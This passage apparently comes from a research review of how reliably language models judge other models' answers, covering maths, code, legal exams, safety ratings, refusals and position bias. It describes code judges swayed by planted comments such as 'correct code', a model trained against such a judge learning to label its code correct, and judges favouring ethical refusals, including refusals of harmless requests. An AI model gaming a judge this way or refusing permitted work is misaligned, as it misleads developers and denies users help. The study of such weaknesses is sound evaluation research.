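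*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found a similar link when two models had to identify the first wrong step in a solution. On both sets of problems, both models were much more accurate on problems they had solved themselves. This link could arise without any transfer of skill, because easy problems are easier both to solve and to mark. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses and found that the most capable solvers weren't always the most reliable at judging students' work. Accuracy at solving the problems ranged from 64.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 97.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

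Training can narrow the gap. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution before its verdict and rewarded it for each one it got right. Among the problems it solved correctly, the share it misjudged fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced the share to 30.4%, while rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. The judge evidently needs both to solve the problem and to use its solution when it compares the answers.

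One of their side results bears on whether a judge applies the same standard across tasks. When they trained Qwen only on mathematics, it became better at picking correct answers, but its agreement with people's votes on ordinary chatbot conversations fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding examples of human preferences to the training raised this agreement to 64.3% and left the solve-to-judge gap almost unchanged. Perhaps training only on mathematics taught Qwen to look for a single right answer even in conversations, and training on both kinds of example let it learn what each kind of task called for.

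### What a reference answer can do

Putting the true answer in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 66.7% to 94.5%. The questions and answer pairs were the same, so a fixed indifference to correctness can't explain all its earlier mistakes. Some of the gain could still come from the judge giving correctness more weight, because an official answer is also a sign that the developer wants correctness checked. Even with the true answer, the 7B model was wrong in 17% of cases. Its accuracy was 94.1% on MATH but only 78.3% on MMLU-Pro and 75.2% on GPQA, so a small judge may fail even at comparing an answer with the reference.

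Newer judges rarely fail this way. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems whose latest version uses 2026 models, has GLM-5.3-Flash mark answers against reference solutions. In a test with known verdicts, GLM correctly marked 202 of 204 target answers and all 481 other answers in the same responses. It agreed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 93.5% of a further 476 answers. In 29 of the 31 disagreements, GLM accepted an answer that DeepSeek rejected, so the judges differed mainly in strictness. Four people who didn't know which judge was which agreed with GLM in 27 of the 31 cases.

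Results on riddles and other puzzles are similar. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) uses human-written puzzles with solutions verified by a community of solvers. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged 1,540 answers to these puzzles, and each pair of judges agreed on 95% to 97% of them. Replacing one judge with another changed each model's score by at most 1.6 points. Agreement was lowest, at 90.9%, when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged one model's long replies, perhaps because a long reply can contain several statements that could count as its answer.

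High agreement of this kind is weak evidence of how these judges would weigh correctness against other qualities, because the developer has decided that only correctness counts and has told the judge what is correct.

### Programs that researchers can run

A reference is less useful for code, because a correct program needn't resemble it. Researchers can instead run the programs, which gives them a reliable verdict to compare with the judge's. Jiang and colleagues built CodeJudgeBench from 1,055 programming-contest problems, using answers by strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An answer counts as good if it passes all the tests for the problem and as bad otherwise. The judge has to pick the good answer by reading, without running any code, and can't declare a tie.

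The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three tasks. In code generation, the judge compares two programs written for the same problem. In code repair, it also gets a faulty program with its error message and compares two attempts to fix the program. In test generation, it compares two test cases, each with an input and an expected output, and picks the one with the correct output. The benchmark averages accuracy over both orders in which the answers can be shown, so guessing gives 50%, unlike on JudgeBench.

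| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Only the first four models reason at length before they answer. Self-Taught-70B was trained specifically as a judge, but Qwen3-8B beat it on all three tasks with about a ninth as many parameters. As with o3-mini, the ability to work through a problem mattered more than training in how to judge.

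All six judges were most accurate on repair and least accurate on test generation. The criterion was the same in all three tasks, so the difference probably comes from how much help the judge gets in applying it. In repair, an error message shows one way the original program failed, and the judge can check whether each repair fixes it. In test generation, the judge has only the problem statement and must work out the correct output itself. Jiang and colleagues add that models probably see fewer examples of test generation in training.

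Accuracy also depended on which model had written the programs. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jiang and colleagues suspect that coding style or formatting influenced the verdicts. But Gemini is stronger at coding, so the problems it sometimes fails are probably harder, and its bugs less obvious. A judge that judged only on correctness could therefore show the same difference.

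When ten of the judges marked each program separately from 1 to 5, they gave both programs in a pair the same mark 37% to 60% of the time. Missed bugs would produce many such ties, because a judge that detects no bugs in either program will give both a high mark. If style had strongly affected the marks, more of them should have differed, although a five-point scale could hide small differences.

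*CodeJudgeBench* also tested judges with parts of each answer removed. Average accuracy was 71.4% with the whole reply, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with the code alone. Comments can describe what the code is meant to do, which makes it easier to notice when it does something else. The effect was small, and Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without comments. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier research that code judges can approximate human preferences on average but are sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt.

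### Comments, names and unused code

Comments can also mislead judges. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the original comments and asked judges whether each program was correct. Then they made changes that didn't affect what the programs did, such as adding the comment "correct code" or replacing every variable name with 24 random letters.

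The researchers report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect programs. Together, these figures can distinguish a judge that has become worse at telling good programs from bad ones from a judge that has only become more lenient. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the ability to tell them apart as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of correct programs that the judge accepts, F is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts, and z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge that can't tell the two kinds of program apart accepts equal shares of both, so its d′ is 0. If a judge becomes more lenient but no worse at telling them apart, H and F both rise and d′ stays the same. The table applies this formula to GPT-4o's published results for Python.

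| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted (H) | Incorrect programs accepted (F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 1.36 |
| Comment "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 1.44 |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 1.29 |
| Comment implying a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 1.38 |
| Random variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 1.28 |
| Unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% | 1.21 |
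| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 1.20 |

With 200 programs of each kind, d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so most of these differences could be chance. GPT-4o's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones stayed about the same, but how readily it accepted programs changed a great deal. The comment "correct code" made it accept nearly half of the incorrect programs, and comments describing the wrong task made it reject about 40% of the correct ones. The comment "correct code" influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet even more, raising the share of correct Python programs it accepted from 64.2% to 82.8% and the share of incorrect ones from 19.3% to 34.7%.

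The judges seem to have treated comments as evidence of correctness. They were asked only whether the program was correct, so the results don't show that they valued comments for their own sake. A comment describing the wrong task might reasonably make a reader suspect that the programmer had misunderstood the problem, but a bare claim of correctness is very weak evidence. The judges probably relied on such clues because they couldn't tell from reading the code whether it was correct. Asking them to write test cases first didn't remove the effects. All the judges in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, and models that can trace a program reliably should need such clues less.

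When a judge compares two programs directly, a comment that appears in both should affect them about equally and mostly cancel out, so it matters mainly when only one program has it. A developer who trains a model using a judge swayed by such comments could end up with a model that labels all its code correct.

### A legal exam

Law has official answers but nothing like a test suite. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a written part, in which candidates analyse a case and draft a judgment. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but the official committee failed all of them on the written part.

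The researchers also had a language model assess the answers, and its assessments often differed from the committee's. The method relies on a judge with a reference answer being able to assess a text as well as a person can. Karp and colleagues found that the models invented material, cited legal provisions incorrectly and argued weakly. A reference answer can help a judge notice a missing required point, but it helps much less with a false citation that the reference never mentions, because the judge has to know or look up what the provision says.

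The exam therefore shows that a reference isn't always enough, but we can't tell from it whether the judge missed the false citations or noticed them and gave a well-organised draft more credit than the committee did.

The committee's marks are also less reliable than the result of running a program. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes 15 scripts from a German practice exam that 15 or 16 graders each marked with the same model solution. On average, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. German law also forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution wrong because it differs from the model solution, or to penalise a mistake again in the steps that follow from it. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders follow either rule. A judge that only matches answers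 against a reference would probably break both, even if it gave correctness the same weight as the examiners did.

### Separating low weight from missed errors

An experiment can test whether a judge gives correctness little weight or fails to notice errors by making the errors easier to find while keeping the judge's criteria the same. The researcher plants one error in a copy of each correct answer, leaving the style and length unchanged. The judge compares each pair in both orders under its ordinary prompt, then again with help that exposes the error, such as a verified solution or the result of a failed test.

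In the weighted-sum model, a judge's log-odds of picking the correct answer equal the weight it gives correctness multiplied by the difference in correctness it perceives. Suppose two judges both pick the correct answer 70% of the time without help, a log-odds of 0.85. With help, the first rises to 95% (2.94) and the second only to 72% (0.94). If the help exposes the whole error, the first judge had perceived only about 29% of it before (0.85 / 2.94), so its problem was detection. The second had already perceived about 90% of it (0.85 / 0.94) but gives correctness little weight.

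Showing the judge a verified solution may also make it give correctness more weight, since the solution suggests that correctness is what counts. Researchers can control for this by putting a verified solution in both versions of the prompt but taking it from a different problem in one of them. Both prompts then contain the same hint, but only one helps the judge find the error. Sun and colleagues' test with the true answer lacked this control, so their large gains are good evidence of poor detection, but some of the gain may have come from the added weight on correctness.

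The researcher can then rewrite the incorrect answers in better prose, while still giving the judge help that exposes the errors. If the first judge picks the correct answer 80% of the time instead of 95%, its log-odds have fallen from 2.94 to 1.39. The better prose shifted the log-odds by 1.55, about half as much as the error did. This ratio measures how much weight the judge gives style relative to correctness when the error is exposed.

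Another check is to ask the judge, in a new conversation, whether each answer contains an error, and then look at the pairs in which it found an error only in the incorrect answer. If the judge preferred that answer in the earlier comparison, poor error detection probably doesn't explain the preference, although the judge may have detected the error only when asked to look for one.

The same method works for an essay with a planted factual error, if the error matters about as much to the essay as the false step does to the proof. If a judge misses no errors but still weighs correctness against style differently in proofs and essays, then its standard depends on the task.

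## Safety prompts: which harms count, and how refusals are judged

When a request is unsafe, the most useful answer may also do the most damage. "Better" can then mean more helpful or less harmful, and which answer is better can depend on which meaning the judge applies. A judge of proofs seldom has to choose between helping the user and preventing harm, because a false step makes a proof less useful to anyone who relies on it.

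### One request, three replies

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's text messages. One model gives instructions. Another only refuses. A third refuses, but also explains that secret monitoring is often illegal, suggests ways for the user to raise their suspicions with the partner, and describes how people can check their own phones for tracking software. The judge scores each reply out of 4.

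| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 4 |
| Refusal with safe help | 2 | 3 |

The refusal with safe help loses a mark for harmlessness because someone spying on a partner could learn from it what the partner might look for. The next table shows the weighted totals under three sets of weights.

| Weights | Full answer | Bare refusal | Refusal with safe help |
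|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 2, harmlessness 0.5 | **8** | 2 | 5.5 |
| Helpfulness 1, harmlessness 1 | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| Helpfulness 0.5, harmlessness 2 | 2 | **8** | 7 |

Each reply ranks first under one set of weights. The refusal that offers safe help ranks first whenever helpfulness has between 0.5 and 1.5 times the weight of harmlessness.

The result also depends on which harms the judge counts. If it doesn't count the risk that a spy might learn from the safety advice, the refusal with safe help scores 4 for harmlessness and beats the bare refusal whenever helpfulness has any weight. A judge could also treat harm as a limit, rejecting every reply that scores below 3 for harmlessness and choosing the most helpful of the rest. It would then pick the refusal with safe help, however much weight it gave helpfulness.

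Many safety tests record only whether the model refused, so they can't show differences between refusals. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), for example, gives the same label to a one-line "Sorry, I can't help with that" and a reply that declines to write a mocking tweet but offers to write a respectful one.

Which model looks safer can also depend on how much weight each harm gets, even if every score is right. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, used a model judge to score replies to people in distress on six qualities. Recognising a crisis counted for 30% of the total and avoiding harmful advice for 20%. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on recognising crises (9.20 against 8.41 out of 10) and lower on safe advice (9.28 against 9.70). Its total was slightly higher (9.20 against 9.07), but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two weights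 were swapped, the models' totals would be within 0.01 points of each other. With 15% for crises and 35% for advice, GPT-4o would lead.

### Six judges and two kinds of risk

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently judges apply several safety criteria. It uses 300 requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Another 56 concern violence, self-harm and other openly harmful subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests in English, and Google Translate put the requests and replies into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

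Six judges from 2024 and 2025 answered yes or no to six questions about each reply: whether it was safe, was helpful, refused the request, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details well. The study has no human labels, so it measures the judges' consistency but can't show whether their answers are accurate. Its main measure, Krippendorff's alpha, works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. The table shows the judges' agreement on the English replies, with the percentage of matching answers in brackets.

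| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other open harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90%) | 0.78 (90%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77%) | 0.52 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85%) | 0.03 (54%) |

The judges agreed on the safety of regulated advice no more often than they would by chance. Alpha was slightly below zero in all six languages, compared with 0.42 to 0.61 for open harms. The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time for both kinds of request, but alpha was much lower for regulated advice because nearly every reply to those requests counted as helpful.

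Much of the disagreement about safety came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labeled most of the regulated replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Its safety labels matched the other judges' only 45% of the time on average, while each of the others averaged between 79% and 85%. Haiku may have followed the instructions more literally than the others did. The prompt's examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". The other judges may have applied this only to bad guidance, or not counted predicting a credit score as advice. In one published example, a judge wrote that a reply deciding on a loan needed no warning because it wasn't financial advice.

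The judges may also have applied their own idea of safety instead of the written one. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges with different safety policies, including some that permitted content the judges would normally reject. The judges mostly kept to their usual boundary, but they did use new information when they had no strong default. On 194 prompts with recent slang or events, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed unsafe prompts and false alarms, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A written criterion may therefore work best when it matches the judge's default, as the sentence about refusing harmful requests probably did when it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on RewardBench 2. However, Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some judges did adapt when a strict definition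 became more lenient.

Judges may also have agreed more on violence than on regulated requests partly because refusals are easy to recognise. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused the openly harmful requests or answered them with standard warnings, but it almost never refused the regulated ones. A judge can call a refusal safe without working out how much harm an answer could do, so judges might agree less on detailed replies about violence.

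Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same answers in all six languages. For open harms, the judges' alphas ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for safety and from 0.86 to 0.99 for refusal. On the safety of regulated advice, GPT-4o-mini was perfectly consistent, apparently because it called every reply safe, so its consistency doesn't show that it can judge safety. Haiku gave matching labels only 80% of the time but had the highest alpha, 0.58, because it used both labels.

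The researchers reworded each regulated reply in ten ways, and the alphas for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. They treat the versions as equal in meaning, but some changes could justify a different verdict. One version made the recommendation more cautious, and another cut the reply to a sentence or two, which could remove an explanation.

In one case, a user gave a woman's detailed finances and asked for her credit score range, and the model replied in one sentence that it was between 700 and 750. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English reply safe. It rated the Hindi translation unsafe because a definite answer without a disclaimer could mislead, and the human annotator agreed with that verdict. Gemini may have failed to detect the missing disclaimer in English. But in several other cases it described a safety problem under "helpfulness" or "warnings" and still rated the reply safe, so it had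 detected the problem but not counted it in the safety rating.

Agreement with people also varies by type of harm. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 chose the safer of two replies. They matched trained annotators 66% to 78% of the time on child sexual abuse material but only 47% to 59% on self-harm. The self-harm figures come from only 108 pairs. The judges also had to call equally safe replies a tie, while the annotators could choose the one of higher quality, so some of the disagreement may concern quality, not safety.

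### How a narrow definition raises agreement

Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, report much better agreement. They studied models that write out their reasoning before a final answer, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash score both the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles. A score of 4 or 5 meant "unsafe". Three people scored 80 samples the same way, which gave 1,600 scores per rater. The table shows the average Cohen's kappa for the unsafe label.

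| Pairs of raters | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and person | 0.708 | 0.741 |
| Two people | 0.623 | 0.683 |
| Two judges | 0.717 | 0.748 |

The judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. Haiku was also a judge in this study, so a general inability to judge safety can't explain why it disagreed with the other judges about regulated advice. The tasks were very different, though, because this study's rubric described what each score meant for each principle rather than asking whether a reply was safe. For physical harm, a detailed description of a harmful act gets 3, while step-by-step instructions for causing harm get 4. The line between safe and unsafe thus depends largely on whether the text contains instructions, which a reader can check.

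Such a rule can greatly increase agreement between raters. Suppose that, of 100 replies, 30 give harmful instructions, 30 describe harmful acts without instructions and 40 are harmless. Without the rule, one rater marks both the instructions and the descriptions as unsafe, and another marks only the instructions. They agree on 70 replies. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, so kappa is 0.24 / 0.54, or about 0.44. If the rubric says that only instructions count, both raters mark the same 30 replies and kappa rises to 1, though they may still disagree about whether the descriptions are dangerous.

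Developers can use the narrower label to count replies that contain harmful instructions. It doesn't show that judges and people share a standard of safety, and it can miss real harm. For example, an overconfident credit score could mislead a lender even though it contains no instructions for hurting anyone.

The kappas for the 20 principles may also make the judges look better than they are. Most principles are irrelevant to any given text, and raters can easily agree that, for example, an answer about poison doesn't interfere with an election. Pooling the principles mixes these easy decisions with the difficult ones, which may raise agreement, much as pooling several benchmarks raised the agreement between people's and models' scores.

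*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) shows the same pattern within a single study. Three judges checked translations and summaries of sensitive material. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was about 0.98 on whether the model had refused for ethical or content reasons, and 0.75 to 0.80 on whether it had added a disclaimer. They couldn't consistently score whether the model had sanitised the text. Judges can recognise a refusal from the reply alone, but to score sanitising they have to compare the reply with the original and decide how much softening is too much.

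### How judges and users rate refusals

Judges can agree that a reply is a refusal and still differ from people on whether it is a good reply. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compared the judgments of Chatbot Arena visitors with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, on the same 49,938 pairs of replies. The models judged the pairs using MT-Bench's standard prompt format.

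A trained classifier, about 88% accurate, sorted the replies. Ethical refusals cite harm, law or morality, while technical refusals cite a limitation, such as having no access to current news. The table shows how often each kind of reply won, with its share of the non-tied comparisons in brackets.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
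| Ethical refusal | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

Users preferred an ethical refusal in only 8% of comparisons, while GPT-4o did so in 31%. Part of this gap comes from ties. Users called 41% of these comparisons a tie and GPT-4o only 19%, but ethical refusals lost about equally often with both (51% and 50%), so nearly all of the difference in ties went to wins. GPT-4o also called fewer ties than users on ordinary answers, where the difference was split almost evenly between wins and losses. Leaving out ties, the gap in wins is still 24 points for ethical refusals, compared with about 5 for technical ones.

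Pasch also adjusted for the reply's length, its similarity to the request and the kind of reply it competed with. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal then lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users therefore penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalised technical refusals more.

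Pasch doesn't claim that either side is right. Users whose requests are refused have an obvious reason to vote against the refusal, whereas a model judge's verdict may also reflect the harm an answer could do to other people. The analysis doesn't separate refusals of dangerous requests from refusals of harmless ones, so GPT-4o's preference could be good judgment, excessive caution or some of each.

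Users' dislike of refusals shows in their behaviour as well as their votes. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared nearly identical risky requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In seven of the 13 cases with precise estimates, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points; the other six showed no clear effect. Some users who sent another message were repeating the refused request, so continuing the conversation doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied.

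User studies generally find that people prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives to plain denials, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. But explanations don't always help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested justified their refusals on ethical grounds, the kind of refusal that Chatbot Arena users voted against most often.

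### A safety standard or a learned response

Judges may favour ethical refusals because they give weight to preventing harm. They may also have learned to favour the wording itself. Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, often with an apology and a moral explanation, so a model could come to prefer that wording whether or not it makes a reply safer.

Pasch's results show that the judges did not simply favor all refusals, because they rated technical refusals no more favorably than users did. But ethical refusals differ from technical ones in wording, in purpose and in the requests that prompt them. His figures could come from judges that reward safety or from judges that have only learned to reward moral language. Pasch notes that he did not identify the cause.

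Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that wording unrelated to safety, such as an apology, could change which of two replies a judge called safer. Most of their judges favoured apologetic wording, though one was biased against it. The effect was usually weaker when the replies differed in substance, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Combining judges with opposite biases reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

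*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a similar mistake. Asked in Telugu about an advertising campaign with a faked spokesperson, a model gave a step-by-step plan followed by a short section on ethics. The judge found the reply acceptable because it discussed ethics. Wording can also make a harmless request look dangerous. In *OR-Bench* (2024), judges could label a question about which stock trading methods are illegal as toxic because it contained the word "illegal".

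Judges may have a safety standard despite these errors. An apology can be reasonable evidence that a model has refused, and a judge that relies on it, as the code judges relied on comments, may give real weight to harmlessness but detect it badly. The close agreement between judges and people in *Chain of Risk* also suggests that judges can assess more than the form of a reply when the rubric specifies what to look for.

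The best way to separate the explanations is to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. A judge with a safety standard should prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and a correct answer when it only sounds dangerous. A judge responding to the look of a refusal should prefer the refusal in both cases. If the judge prefers a refusal when the request is harmless, the researcher can ask it separately what harm the answer could do. If it replies "none", a safety standard doesn't explain its preference, but if it names an imaginary danger, it may be applying a safety standard to a mistaken belief.

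Alloula and colleagues suggest another test, replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2 and defining each number in the prompt. They predict that judges will then follow the written policy more closely, because judges have not learned in training where to draw the line between 1 and 2. If they are right, a judge can understand a policy and still fail to apply it when the prompt uses the word "safe".

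## Answer order, length and authorship: do the biases change with the task?

An answer's position in the prompt, its padding and the name of the model that wrote it are not evidence of quality in any task, whereas an apology is at least weak evidence that a reply refuses a request. These are the last three terms of the weighted-sum model: position, padding and model name. If their size depends on the task, a judge can be less reliable on essays than on proofs even though it applies the same standard to both.

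### Answer order in 2023

Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having three judges compare pairs of answers in both orders. GPT-3.5 answered the first part of each MT-Bench question twice, which gave 80 pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and an early Claude in 23.8%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-4 favoured the first answer in 30.0% of cases and the second in 5.0%, while Claude favoured the first in 75.0% and never favoured the second.

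Claude's preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A", which the default prompt always gave to that answer. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its inconsistent verdicts now favoured the second answer more often than the first.

The paper also breaks the results down by category. The breakdown doesn't name the judge, but its averages are almost the same as GPT-4's overall figures.

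| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 76% | 20% | 4% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Scientific knowledge | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% | 4% |

Position bias seems to depend heavily on the task in these results, but it also varied with the models being compared. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped in 67.5% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude, and in 98.8% of those between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. The judge and the prompt were the same, so the difference probably came from how close the answers were in quality.

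### How a constant effect can look like a task difference

A fixed bonus for coming first matters mainly when two answers are close in quality. If the bonus is 0.5 in log-odds in every task, an answer that is better by 3 wins with probability 0.97 when shown first and 0.92 when shown second. An answer that is better by only 0.2 wins with probability 0.67 when shown first and 0.43 when shown second, so whichever answer comes first is more likely to win.

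A judge that always picked the more likely winner would be consistent on every pair with the wide gap and on none of the others. If 86% of the mathematics pairs and 42% of the writing pairs had the wide gap, this judge would match the table's consistency figures for both categories, even though its position effect was the same in each.

There is a way to check whether the effect really is constant. Let q be the difference in quality and b the bonus for coming first. When a judge's choices also vary by chance, it will sometimes pick the first answer in both orders and sometimes the second answer in both orders. The ratio of these two probabilities is

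P(first both times) / P(second both times) = e^(q + b) × e^(b − q) = e^(2b)

With a bonus of 0.5, the judge is inconsistent on about 10% of pairs with a wide quality gap and 53% of pairs with a narrow one, but its inconsistent verdicts favour the first answer 2.7 times as often as the second in both groups. If the judge doesn't call ties and each verdict is independent of the other, this ratio depends only on the bonus, whereas the inconsistency rate also depends on how close the answers are.

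In the 2023 figures, the ratio is 27 to 1 for scientific knowledge, 15 to 1 for roleplay and the humanities, about 4 to 1 for writing and close to 1 to 1 for extraction. In mathematics, the judge favoured the second answer more often than the first. The advantage of coming first therefore seems to have been large on open questions and small or absent in mathematics and extraction, where most inconsistent verdicts may have been due to chance.

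This evidence is thin, because the percentages are all multiples of two, which suggests 50 comparisons per category, drawn from only ten questions. Mathematics would then have seven inconsistent verdicts, two favoring the first answer and five favoring the second. The judge could also declare ties, which the formula ignores. Still, closely matched answers alone are unlikely to explain the whole table.

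### Position bias in newer judges

How often a judge changes its verdict is a separate question from how strongly it favours one position. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures position bias by repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines position consistency as how often a judge picks the same answer after the answers swap positions, and preference fairness as how far it favours certain positions. The published version of *Judging the Judges* covers 15 judges and 22 tasks, with more than 150,000 evaluations.

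*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the share of wins for the answer labelled "A" differed from one half. The difference was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and largest for Qwen 3 8B (0.192). Yet Gemini changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs in the Sage tests by Feng and colleagues. Both results can hold if its inconsistent verdicts favoured each position about equally often. Such changes mostly cancel out in a ranking based on many questions, but they make any single verdict unreliable.

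The best comparison of old and new judges uses CALM, a set of tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each test changes something in the prompt that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, and counts how often the verdict stays the same. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) repeated nine of the twelve tests in October 2026. To remove changes due to chance, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed on the repeat.

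Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6%.

Decision models don't explain their verdicts, and all eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had position bias. In one of them, up to 24% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Two of the eight, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was among the five language-model judges with little position bias. The bias therefore depends on how developers adapt and question a model as well as on the model itself. Lukassen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra training, the format of the request or the missing explanation caused the bias to return.

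Some judges from the years between strongly favour the second answer, the opposite of the bias seen in the judges of 2023. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare summaries from the SummEval collection in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs. It chose the second answer both times for 794 of these pairs and the first answer both times for only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second answer, by 273 pairs to 27.

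DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs and a slight lean, 68 to 38. But on pairs of creative texts, Chen and colleagues found that the same model changed its verdict 62.0% of the time, compared with 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek may have a larger position effect on stories than on summaries, or the stories may have been harder for it to tell apart. The direction of its changed verdicts on stories would help decide between these explanations.

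Consistency can also depend on which quality the judge is assessing, even when the texts are the same. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare 600 pairs of research proposals in both orders. The percentages below are for the proposals that drew on papers found online.

| Criterion | Same verdict in both orders, Sol | Same verdict in both orders, Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.5% | 88.2% |
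| Expected effectiveness | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Feasibility | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Clarity | 91.2% | 74.2% |
| Significance | 83.2% | 73.3% |

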